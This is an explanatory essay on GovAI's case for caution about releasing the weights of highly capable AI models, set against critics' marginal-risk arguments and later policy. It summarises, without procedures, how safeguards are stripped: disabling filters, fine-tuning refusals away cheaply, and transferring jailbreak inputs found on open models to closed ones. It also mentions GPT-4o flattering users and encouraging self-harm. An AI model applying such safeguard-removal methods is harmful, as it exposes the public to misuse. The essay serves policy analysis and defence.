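# GovAI's case for caution about open-sourcing highly capable AI models

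## GovAI's argument that developers lose control once a model's weights are public

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The trained weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A much shorter piece of code, called the architecture, specifies how the weights fit together. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and suitable hardware can run the model, because the remaining software is easy to write.

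Having the weights also lets a person change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. Developers themselves use it to make a model helpful and to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged and adds software around the model, such as a search engine, a memory, a calculator, or a loop that keeps prompting the model until it has finished a long task.

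A developer can give customers access to a model without releasing its weights by offering an application programming interface, or API. The model stays on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet and get the outputs back. The developer can filter and log this traffic, turn customers away or replace the model.

In 2023 the large AI companies released their models in different ways. OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an API, as Anthropic did with Claude 2. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, but someone leaked them online within about a week. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, as a public download. Meanwhile, some advocates were pressing for the European Union's AI Act to exempt open-source developers from regulation.

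That September, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to publish in this way. Elizabeth Seger was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. Her 21 co-authors came from GovAI and from universities and institutes in Britain, the United States and Canada. The authors stated on the first page that, because the group was so large, being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. Seger said in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, that this "includes me".

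### The thesis and its limits

Seger and colleagues use "open-sourcing" to mean making at least a model's architecture and trained weights freely available to the public. The term's older meaning in software is stricter, since a licence must meet ten criteria to count as open source. Llama 2's licence did not meet them, because Meta restricted commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the outputs to train other large language models. Seger and colleagues leave licence terms out of their definition because breaches are hard to trace once the model is on someone else's computer, and a person planning serious harm will not worry about breaking a licence.

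GovAI's argument is about highly capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. GovAI avoided the more common term "frontier model" because a model can fall behind the state of the art and remain just as dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), which Seger co-wrote, cites estimates that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trail closed models by only 6 to 12 months.

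The risks in question are extreme, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. As a measure of extreme harm, Seger and colleagues cite tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They argue that for some highly capable models likely to appear soon, these risks may outweigh the benefits of open-sourcing, and that developers should then not publish the weights, "at least not initially". A model too risky to release one year might become safe later, as defences improve. In the meantime, they recommend risk assessments and more limited sharing, such as widening access in stages.

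Seger and her co-authors acknowledged that open-sourcing had, up to 2023, brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI development. They did not claim that any existing model was already too risky, or predict how risky the next generation would be. They did call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks, which is consistent with making no prediction if the assumption is a rule for planning. Critics later disputed how much evidence supported that assumption. Seger told Filan that she thought no system then in existence could do such harm, and that the paper was "very pro-open source in the vast majority of cases".

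### A release that nobody can reverse

The weights of a large model usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, and people can copy and share them without leaving a trace. Seger and colleagues write that the developer has no "undo" function if a serious danger comes to light after publication. The LLaMA leak had shown months earlier how fast weights can spread, even when the developer never meant to publish them.

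In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI has since published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report has over 3 million downloads a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and posted a corrected one, but every existing copy would have kept working.

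If releasing a model's weights turns out to be a mistake, being unable to reverse the release makes the harm worse. How much worse depends on what people can do with the copies.

### What users can remove and what they can add

Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are separate from the model, so people who run the model themselves don't have to use them. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, came with a filter that was easy to disable. In later releases, the company instead removed inappropriate images from the training data so there would be less for a filter to catch.

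Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can train them away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects later experiments and describes such safety training as shallow and cheap to reverse. In one, Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens it. A company that adapts an open model for customer service might therefore weaken its refusals unintentionally.

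Publishing a model's weights can also help people attack other models whose weights are private. In 2023, researchers used the weights of open models to find inputs that made those models answer requests they would normally refuse, and the same inputs worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

Fine-tuning can also restore a dangerous ability that the developer had trained out of a model, or strengthen a weak one. The owner of an API can inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, but nobody inspects what people do with a downloaded copy. Seger and colleagues concede that this is harder than removing a filter, because it takes a suitable data set, computing power, and skill at about the level of a graduate course in machine learning. So far, people have mostly made the easier kinds of changes. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that have been fine-tuned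 specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These findings are grave evidence of misuse, but they do not show that anyone has fine-tuned an open model to give competent advice on weapons.

Users can also build software around a model without changing its weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered one prompt at a time. AutoGPT, an open-source program that used these models, took a broad goal from the user, then generated and answered the follow-up prompts itself.

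The chemistry program ChemCrow is the more telling example. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to specialist software, with 17 tools in the version GovAI's paper cites and 18 in a later one. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning about the task, then names a tool and an input for it. The program pauses the text, runs the tool and returns the result to GPT-4. These steps repeat until GPT-4 reaches an answer.

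On its own, GPT-4 could not consistently convert a compound's systematic name into its molecular structure. With ChemCrow's tools, it planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts and carried them out on a robotic laboratory platform at IBM, adjusting its instructions when the platform rejected them. Expert chemists who compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on a range of tasks strongly preferred ChemCrow. GPT-4 alone did better only on easier tasks, which it could answer almost entirely from memory. But when Bran and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers, it gave higher average marks to the unaided ones, which were fluent and often wrong.

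The model was the same in both conditions, so a safety test of GPT-4 alone would have understated what a user with chemistry software could get out of it. Automated grading might have hidden the difference. Bran and colleagues also built in a check that stops the program when a request involves a controlled chemical, but whoever writes the scaffolding decides whether to include one.

### Patches that users have reason to refuse

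When a developer corrects a flaw in a model behind an API, every customer gets the correction, but each user of an open model has to download it. Seger and colleagues point out that even users of ordinary open-source software fail to install patches more often than not, because they do not know that their version is out of date or because the new one is incompatible with their other programs.

A software patch normally improves the program, but a safety patch for a model often removes a capability, which also gives some users a reason not to install it. If a patch stops an image generator from producing nudes, an artist who wants to make nudes will keep the old version, and someone with malicious plans has an even stronger motive to avoid a safety patch.

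This argument is based on incentives, and in 2023 it had no figures to support it. Seger told Filan that she did not know whether people take up model updates less often than software updates. Filan offered a counterexample, KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. Researchers had found ways to beat it with otherwise poor play, its developers were working on fixes, and the same researchers were testing those fixes and publishing the results. KataGo's users wanted the repaired version because the flaw made the program worse at Go. The patching argument is therefore strong when a fix takes something away from the user, which is usually true of safeguards against misuse but usually not of repairs to ordinary defects.

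Before release, the developer tests the safety of one set of weights, with its filters on and perhaps a few tools attached. After an open release, people can change all three. Seger and colleagues conclude that a model that behaves safely under restricted access may not do so once its weights are public. In a footnote, they write that a model's possible behaviours can shift "in unpredictable ways untestable at the pre-release stage".

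GovAI concedes in the same footnote that nobody can be sure they have seen everything a closed model might do either. "Untestable" is also too strong if it means that tests reveal nothing. A developer can fine-tune its own model for dangerous tasks before release, a method known as malicious fine-tuning, and GovAI wants outside testers to have fine-tuning access at that stage. But the developer cannot try out data sets, tools and training methods that do not exist yet.

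### What it costs to use a finished model

How many people could do any of this? Seger and colleagues work through the case of Llama-2-70B, the largest version of Llama 2. Meta reported that training it took 1,720,320 hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. The authors assume that each hour cost Meta between $1 and $2:

- 1,720,320 hours × $1 ≈ $1.7 million
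- 1,720,320 hours × $2 ≈ $3.4 million

The finished model takes up about 129 gigabytes, so it fits on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In September 2023, anyone could rent such a GPU for about $2 an hour, or $4 for the pair. At that rate, the lower estimate of the training cost would cover 430,000 hours, or 49 years, of continuous use.

These are 2023 prices for computing time only, and they exclude Meta's staff, data and failed experiments. The ratio between the prices matters most. Few organisations could spend millions of dollars on a training run, but a student could afford to work with the resulting model for an evening.

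The $4 pays for running the model, not for changing it. GovAI says only that fine-tuning costs much less than building a model from scratch. In a later experiment, cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training in the chat version of Llama-2-70B for under $200 of computing, less than one eight-thousandth of the lower training estimate. But removing refusals is cheap partly because the model already has the knowledge. Teaching it something new requires data that may be hard to get.

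Running a model for millions of requests is expensive too, which limits some forms of misuse, such as flooding a social network with propaganda. Other forms might take very few requests. Seger and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants to disable a power grid may need the model to find only one critical weakness.

Training gets cheaper as well. A model comparable to GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and, in theory, $450,000 by September 2022. Keeping weights private therefore delays access for people who cannot afford to train their own model, but only until costs fall far enough.

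### Attackers and defenders

Publishing weights helps defenders too, because more people can look for flaws and work on fixes. With ordinary software, this benefit often outweighs the help to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the same holds for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Seger and colleagues use their framework, in which the balance depends on five factors.

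| Factor | Ordinary software flaws | Highly capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession: would people have obtained the thing without publication? | Often yes, since flaws are easy to find | For most people no, since few can pay for training |
| Absorption and application capacity: can they use what they obtain? | Varies with the flaw; some need little skill | Running a model is cheap, and the number of people able to fine-tune one is growing |
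| Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will work on defences? | Many outside programmers can help | Outsiders can help, but the hard problems need scarce talent and computing power |
| Availability of effective solutions: does a good fix exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw completely | Often only a partial fix, because nobody fully understands how the models work inside |
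| Cost of spreading solutions: will the fix reach those who need it? | Automatic updates carry it to many users | Users must choose to update, and some defences require changes in social habits |

Publication most helps people who can use something but can't make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" and note that weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. The Llama 2 figures describe this group.

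Their main reason for expecting AI to favour attackers is that AI misuse tends to exploit social arrangements, which are harder to repair than code. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which engineers cannot patch. Software that detects artificial speech would help only if someone monitored ordinary calls, which would cause false alarms and reduce privacy.

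On these grounds Shevlane and Dafoe argue "tentatively" that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote during the dispute over GPT-2 and considered only security, leaving out all other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Seger and colleagues extend the conclusion to the weights of much stronger models and add other reasons, chiefly that flaws in such models are hard to find and fix. They also call the conclusion tentative, because the balance of harm and benefit will vary by model and use.

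Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Anyone who rejects that advice will find less added risk in any single release. The framework also involves a choice about what counts as defence. Filan suggested to Seger that if one person uses an open model to design a pathogen, others can use it to design the cure. She answered that preventing the misuse was better than an arms race between the two, and added that she had not written on the question. The argument that attackers have the advantage is therefore better developed for flaws in the models than for the damage people might do with them.

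### How far closed models differ

AutoGPT and ChemCrow both ran on OpenAI's closed models. Customers can also fine-tune some closed models. OpenAI offered this for GPT-3.5 in 2023, and in another experiment that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites, Zhan and colleagues used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove the model's protections. People can enhance a model after release without having its weights, so AutoGPT and ChemCrow do not by themselves count against open-sourcing.

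The developer of a closed model can still respond to problems after release. It can watch how customers use the model and read the data they submit for fine-tuning. When something like ChemCrow appears, it can test the model again with the new tools attached, then change the model for everybody, close an account or withdraw the service. Seger and colleagues rightly claim only that such monitoring "may go some way" towards containing the harm, because a developer cannot take back an answer that a user has already read. Where a handful of answers would be enough for a disaster, as in their example of the power grid, monitoring has to succeed at the first attempt. The ability to step in later helps much more against misuse that builds up over many requests, or against a fault like the one in GPT-4o, which becomes apparent only after many people have used the model.

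## The ways of sharing models that GovAI preferred

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still intervene after release, but others miss out on the benefits of open-sourcing. Seger and colleagues examine three claimed benefits: outside experts can evaluate the model, useful progress comes faster, and control over AI spreads beyond a few companies. For each, they ask how well the lessons of open-source software apply to highly capable models, then look for a less risky way to achieve the same benefit.

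### How much of each benefit depends on public weights

Public weights help outside evaluators more with some kinds of fault than with others. Developers can usually fix self-contained bugs, such as a login failure or a leak of user data, easily once somebody reports them. Outsiders can find such bugs through an API, although Seger and colleagues concede that outsiders will find fewer without full access to the code and weights.

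Public weights help more with complex safety problems. A model can have abilities that its developer does not know about until someone tries the right prompt or connects the right tool, and some abilities appear only after someone modifies the weights. A large and varied group is more likely to find these abilities, but it will include people who want to use the dangerous ones.

Developers who build new applications gain most from public weights, because they can adapt the model and test it inside their own product. Frontier research gains less, because in 2023 few organisations outside the large companies had the money, data and staff to train a new foundation model. The computing alone cost $10 million to $100 million. GovAI counted faster growth in capabilities as a benefit only if it contributed more to useful progress than to risk.

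Safety researchers who measure a model's answers can often work through an API, while those who try to align a model with human values typically have to fine-tune it. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, need nearly full access to the weights. GovAI gave this need little importance because the methods of 2023 were not mature enough for the largest models. That judgement is now out of date, since by May 2024 Anthropic had used its access to the weights to apply such methods to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Outside researchers therefore lose more from closed models now than they did when GovAI wrote its paper.

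Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had defended the publication of Stable Diffusion as an alternative to control of AI by a "centralized, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues agree that public weights let more people take part in developing AI. They add that the original developer also gains, because it can build other people's improvements into its own products and hire programmers who already know its tools. Public weights do least to spread influence over how society governs AI, since they give most citizens no say in what companies or regulators decide. To spread that influence, GovAI suggested citizens' assemblies, oversight boards chosen partly by lot, and government regulation.

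Such bodies might influence a company's decisions, but only a copy of the weights would give a hospital or a small country a model that the company cannot withdraw. For dangerous systems, GovAI answers that people can share the results without sharing the model. For example, a few designated users could run a drug-discovery model, and everyone who needs the drugs would get them. This works for medicines but is less convincing for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

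### Staged release

In the staged release that Seger and colleagues describe, a developer first puts a small version of its model behind an API. The developer watches how people use and misuse it, studies the effects on society and fixes the problems it finds. If the results look safe enough, the developer offers a larger version and repeats the process. It can leave the decision about publishing the weights until the end.

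If the developer had to add many safety measures between release stages, it should expect misuse after an open release, because users could then remove those measures.

GovAI admits that a cautious developer may lose customers to competitors that release everything at once, unless regulators impose the same process on the whole industry. It also admits that people who would benefit from the model have to wait.

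In the best-known precedent, OpenAI instead spent 2019 releasing progressively larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. In February it published the weights of the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (roughly, the individual numbers that make up the weights). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

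During those nine months OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Its staff found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI also arranged for four research organisations to study the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Solaiman and colleagues report "minimal evidence of misuse" and give this as one reason for releasing the full model. They acknowledge that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminal groups. The delay gave OpenAI only limited control, because another group had already built and published a similar model.

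OpenAI could not reverse any step of the GPT-2 release. People could fine-tune the published versions however they liked, so any misuse that came to light would have shown what people with the weights could really do. But OpenAI could see only what people discussed or published. A developer that tests a model behind an API can inspect requests and withdraw the model, but it learns only about uses that the API allows.

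Those limits can be severe. A company may restrict what data customers use for fine-tuning and how much fine-tuning they do, and keep the resulting weights to itself. If a trial reveals few problems, it shows that one group of users did little visible harm under those restrictions. It doesn't show how much harm people could do later with the weights and better tools. Anyone planning serious misuse would also have good reason to wait for the weights. Even with the GPT-2 weights public, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two models, "especially when accounting for fine-tuning".

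Results for a small version may not hold for a larger one. Seger and colleagues describe abilities that emerge in large models but not in smaller ones, and note that users sometimes discover new abilities many months after release. A trial that goes badly is therefore a much stronger reason to keep the weights private than a successful trial is to publish them.

Developers also need enough time between stages. Irene Solaiman, first author of the GPT-2 report, wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. In 2022, Stability AI had only 12 days between first offering Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and the leak of the model's weights.

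### Access for selected outsiders

Some research needs more access than an ordinary API provides and cannot be delayed until the weights are public. For this work, a developer can offer a gated download, which gives the weights only to recipients it has vetted. Seger and colleagues want developers to follow a "know-your-customer" rule, borrowed from banking, and keep records of each recipient's proposed use, past activities and funding. They also want developers to mark each copy with a unique fingerprint where possible.

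A gated download gives researchers the most freedom, but any recipient can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA. A fingerprint might identify who leaked them, but the developer could not recover the copies. Letting more independent researchers study a model this way also increases the risk that gating is meant to reduce. OpenAI had already noticed with GPT-2 that each additional partner made a leak or hack more likely.

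Research APIs avoid most of that risk. They keep the weights on the developer's computers but give trusted researchers more freedom than ordinary customers get, especially to fine-tune the model. When GovAI wrote, no developer had fully built one. Researchers who used ordinary APIs sometimes could not interpret their results. One group left OpenAI's InstructGPT out of a comparison with GPT-3 because it could not tell whether the training it wanted to study was the only difference between the two models.

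Whichever method a developer uses, the developer still decides who gets access and what they may do. If more people apply than it can handle, it may favour those it knows or those whose work suits its commercial interests. Seger and colleagues call the result "independence by permissions", meaning that academics do sound work but can study only the questions the developer permits. They suggest that an independent body with members from several interested groups should allocate access, and name Britain's then-new Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate.

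Outside audits have a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before OpenAI released it. Much of this was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. But a developer that chooses its own auditors can pick friendly ones, and outsiders struggle to judge an auditor's skill because the field is new. GovAI proposes compulsory audits for large and potentially dangerous models, with the results either published or shared with a government overseer. This would make bad results harder to ignore, but developers would still have to give auditors enough access to find problems.

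Under a safety bounty, the developer pays any member of the public who reports a new way around its safeguards or an unexpected dangerous ability. An early OpenAI trial for ChatGPT offered $20,000 in API credits and drew more than 1,500 submissions, though OpenAI said they contained few discoveries that its own red teams had missed. The red teams may have been thorough, or people who could only send prompts may have been unlikely to find anything deeper, but the trial doesn't show which. OpenAI did learn which kinds of attack were most common.

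### The five recommendations

Seger and colleagues end with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that publishing the weights of certain models would be too dangerous, at least at first.
2. Developers should make a rigorous risk assessment before deciding, and it must cover how people could modify the model.
3. Developers should consider other ways to achieve the aims of open-sourcing, such as staged release, access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight.
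4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree detailed standards for when to release each component of a model, based on what people can do with different combinations.
5. Governments should oversee open-source models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

The requirement to consider modifications matters most in practice, because users can change a model after it has been assessed. GovAI wants assessors to ask how easily people could remove the safeguards and distribute an uncensored version, and how much fine-tuning could strengthen dangerous abilities. It says red teams must be able to fine-tune the model themselves before release, which it calls "crucial" because it is hard to predict what people will fine-tune a model to do. OpenAI did part of this in 2025, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks before publishing the weights.

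GovAI compares liability and regulation as means of enforcement. Courts can hold a developer liable only after harm occurs, and victims may struggle to prove that the developer was responsible if a criminal misused the model. Regulators can act before release, which matters more when a release cannot be reversed. But regulation usually costs more to comply with, and the industry may gain too much influence over the regulator. GovAI also warns that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. It does not recommend a particular mix of policies.

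### What developers and governments have adopted

Google used a form of staged release for Gemini 4 Carbon, a closed model that it announced on 28 October 2026 and described as its strongest. Selected cyber defenders got access first. According to *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google planned to extend access to other trusted partners, gather feedback and refine the safeguards before a wider release.

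The partners get access through Google's Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 members, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026), applicants undergo a background check, only their internal security teams may use the model, its use is logged, and they may not pass their access on. These conditions are close to the customer checks that GovAI wanted, applied to a service instead of a download.

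The first stage lasted thirteen days. On 10 November, Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Thirteen days may be enough to find common faults, but it is far less than GPT-2's nine months. Google widened the audience without changing the size of the model, and it kept the weights private throughout, so it could still correct mistakes after the wider release.

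The US government has arranged some outside testing itself. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day review before release, but officials cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August the White House showed companies the framework for these tests. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that officials ask to test only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though they might review an open-weight model later if its capabilities increase sharply.

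GovAI's reasoning weighs against exempting open models, since a pre-release test matters most when the developer cannot correct the model afterwards. The exemption matters less while open models trail closed ones, because the government may already have tested a closed model of similar ability. But that test would not show what people could do by fine-tuning the open model. Nine days after the framework meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all.

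Outsiders cannot check whether government testers may fine-tune the models they receive, because the White House has kept its AI review framework secret. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. GovAI had wanted those developers to help write the standards.

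The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for more capable models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. But the Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before publishing weights, a control GovAI had asked governments to consider.

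## The critics' reply that the added risk had not been shown

GovAI wanted developers to withhold a model's weights when the risks of publishing them outweigh the benefits. Most of its critics accepted that a developer cannot take back published weights. They replied that GovAI had not shown how much danger publication adds, since anyone planning harm already has search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and closed models.

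### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the fullest version of this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors included academics at Princeton and Stanford and staff of organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They state that "open release of model weights is irreversible" and that developers cannot monitor what people do with the copies.

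The critics want to know the marginal risk, which is the risk that an open model adds to the risk from closed models and existing technology. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information. A scam email has to get past the recipient's spam filter whether a person or a model wrote it.

GovAI had asked a similar question, whether people would have obtained a model if it had not been published, while Kapoor and colleagues ask whether people could have done the harm without the model. A student who could never have trained Llama 2 gains a great deal from a free copy, but is no more able to do harm with it if a search engine would have worked as well.

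They propose six steps, adapted from computer security, for estimating marginal risk. They then check seven published studies against these steps, one study for each kind of misuse. One of the seven is GovAI's paper, which covers several kinds of misuse, but they examine only its discussion of cyberattacks.

| Step | What the analyst should establish | Their assessment of GovAI's cybersecurity analysis |
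|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Describes the creation of malware in very broad terms and identifies no clear attackers |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | Absent |
| 3. Existing defences | How well society already copes | Gives examples, such as payments for reporting bugs, but does not examine how well they work |
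| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to steps 2 and 3 | Absent: no evidence that open models had helped anyone make malware, and no comparison with the internet or closed models |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences could contain the added risk | Brief, with nothing on using language models for defence |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent: calls the balance between attack and defence tentative but does not analyse it for cybersecurity |

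Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven studies incomplete, all but a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe. Their criticism of GovAI is therefore about missing evidence, and it would still be valid even if the danger turned out to be real.

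The critics also worked through two cases. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could run them first on their own systems. The critics also knew of no attacker who had used an open model for this purpose. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, both spotted the flaw, so withholding Llama 2 would not have kept that ability from anyone with a ChatGPT account.

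The critics' method can also count against open models, as it did for fake sexual images of real people, where they found considerable marginal risk. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and many of these models run on a laptop or a phone. Controlling the models themselves was no longer feasible, so the critics recommended acting against people who distribute versions made for this purpose.

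The low rating for cybersecurity depends on three stated assumptions: defenders will keep better access to the best tools, they will invest in using those tools to improve their security, and better models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The first now holds by a small margin. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. This gives defenders a head start, but a short one for organisations that are slow to repair their systems.

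Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh risks against benefits and does not cover "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has thought of yet. The second limit is serious here, because GovAI worried partly that users would discover new abilities months after release. Nobody can compare an ability with existing tools such as search engines before it is discovered, so the framework neither supports nor defeats GovAI's argument on this point.

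The result also depends on the baseline. If every developer compares its new model with the strongest open model already available (as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, among other comparisons), each release may add little risk while the series adds a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose the policy one would want the entire field to follow avoids this problem, but it requires a developer to take responsibility for other developers' releases too.

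### The evidence on biological weapons

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) tried to follow every source that GovAI had cited on biological weapons. The post applies two tests. The first is whether people could easily get the same information elsewhere. Stopping a model from explaining gunpowder achieves nothing if an encyclopedia explains it. The second is whether information is the real obstacle. Knowing how an atomic bomb works does not get anyone far without refined uranium, so governments control the uranium rather than physics textbooks.

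1a3orn adds that if missing knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of building a weapon, a model can remove only that 0.1%. This is too simple, because knowledge may be the only obstacle left for someone who already has the materials and a laboratory. But anyone who claims that a model would help still has to say which obstacle it removes, and for whom.

The cited sources did badly on both tests. Some were about chemistry programs such as ChemCrow, whose tools human experts had built. 1a3orn argued that anyone able to assemble such a system probably did not need the language model. Others were statements by AI companies. Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that models without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but might become a real danger within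 two to three years. It did not publish the data behind this judgement.

The remaining work was academic. One essay called the advantage of language models over search engines for teaching dangerous topics "an open question". In the one experiment, students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots gave relevant answers. But no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so it could not show what the chatbots had added. A later experiment, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also lacked this comparison.

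1a3orn also pointed out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded both GovAI and much of the research GovAI cited, and suspected that the research was not aimed at finding the truth. The funding is a reason to read the work carefully, but the missing comparison group is much stronger evidence about the quality of the experiments.

One of SecureBio's authors replied under the post, agreeing that a search-engine group would have made the experiment considerably more rigorous and that the results did not show current open models raising the risk from non-experts. The author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a capable model is useful mainly as a cheap tutor that can suggest a protocol or explain experimental design, and less as a store of facts. The author asked whether sceptics would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research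 over the next three to ten years, since the same skills serve both purposes.

Another commenter answered that closed models would also help with innocent-sounding laboratory questions. This is a good objection to treating the tutor's help as a danger specific to open models. The developer of a closed model can refuse obviously dangerous requests and check who its customers are, as the SecureBio author proposed, but biology students also ask most of the questions that a weapon-maker needs to ask.

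One of the paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biorisk literature it cited and of how strongly it made its case. Other commenters objected that 1a3orn had described the paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, when it recommends risk assessments and does not claim that existing models are too risky. They were right about the paper's wording, but the lack of evidence about existing models still matters because GovAI had little other evidence for judging how soon dangerous models would arrive.

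### An assumption about the next generation

GovAI declined to predict how risky the next generation of models would be but called it prudent to assume that the risk could be extreme. In its first recommendation it went further and said that some highly capable models "will be" too dangerous to publish at first, but it did not say when such models would appear.

The evidence needed for such an assumption depends on what people do because of it. If it only leads developers to test their models before publishing the weights, weak evidence is enough, because testing is a small burden compared with an irreversible mistake. Withholding a useful model from everyone or requiring a licence is a bigger step and needs stronger evidence. GovAI recommended measures of both kinds, but the evidence it cited in 2023 was adequate only for the less burdensome ones.

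Rules that look neutral can also burden open developers much more than closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers would find it difficult or impossible to obey a law holding them responsible for what others do with their models, because they cannot see or stop that use. They wanted governments to fund independent research first and to consider further measures if the research found significant marginal risks.

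Researchers can run controlled experiments before anyone is harmed, so they can gather evidence without recklessly waiting for a disaster. By February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could cite two experiments that included a comparison with the internet. Neither found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack.

### Publishing a model and building it

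Another early response to GovAI's paper was to ask whether the gravest risks come from publishing highly capable models or from building and deploying them at all. If a model can help someone make a weapon, keeping it closed prevents that only while the weights stay secret and the safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, since users can get around an API's safeguards too.

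GovAI's argument about irreversibility still holds against this objection, but only for harm that a developer could have prevented by noticing a problem after release and then changing or withdrawing the model. A marginal-risk estimate should measure what share of the total harm this is, compared with the harm that would happen anyway.

### The American government's position

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to examine open weights, a job that went to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the government not to restrict the weights of currently available systems. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it said the government should instead collect evidence, be ready to respond quickly to specific risks, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

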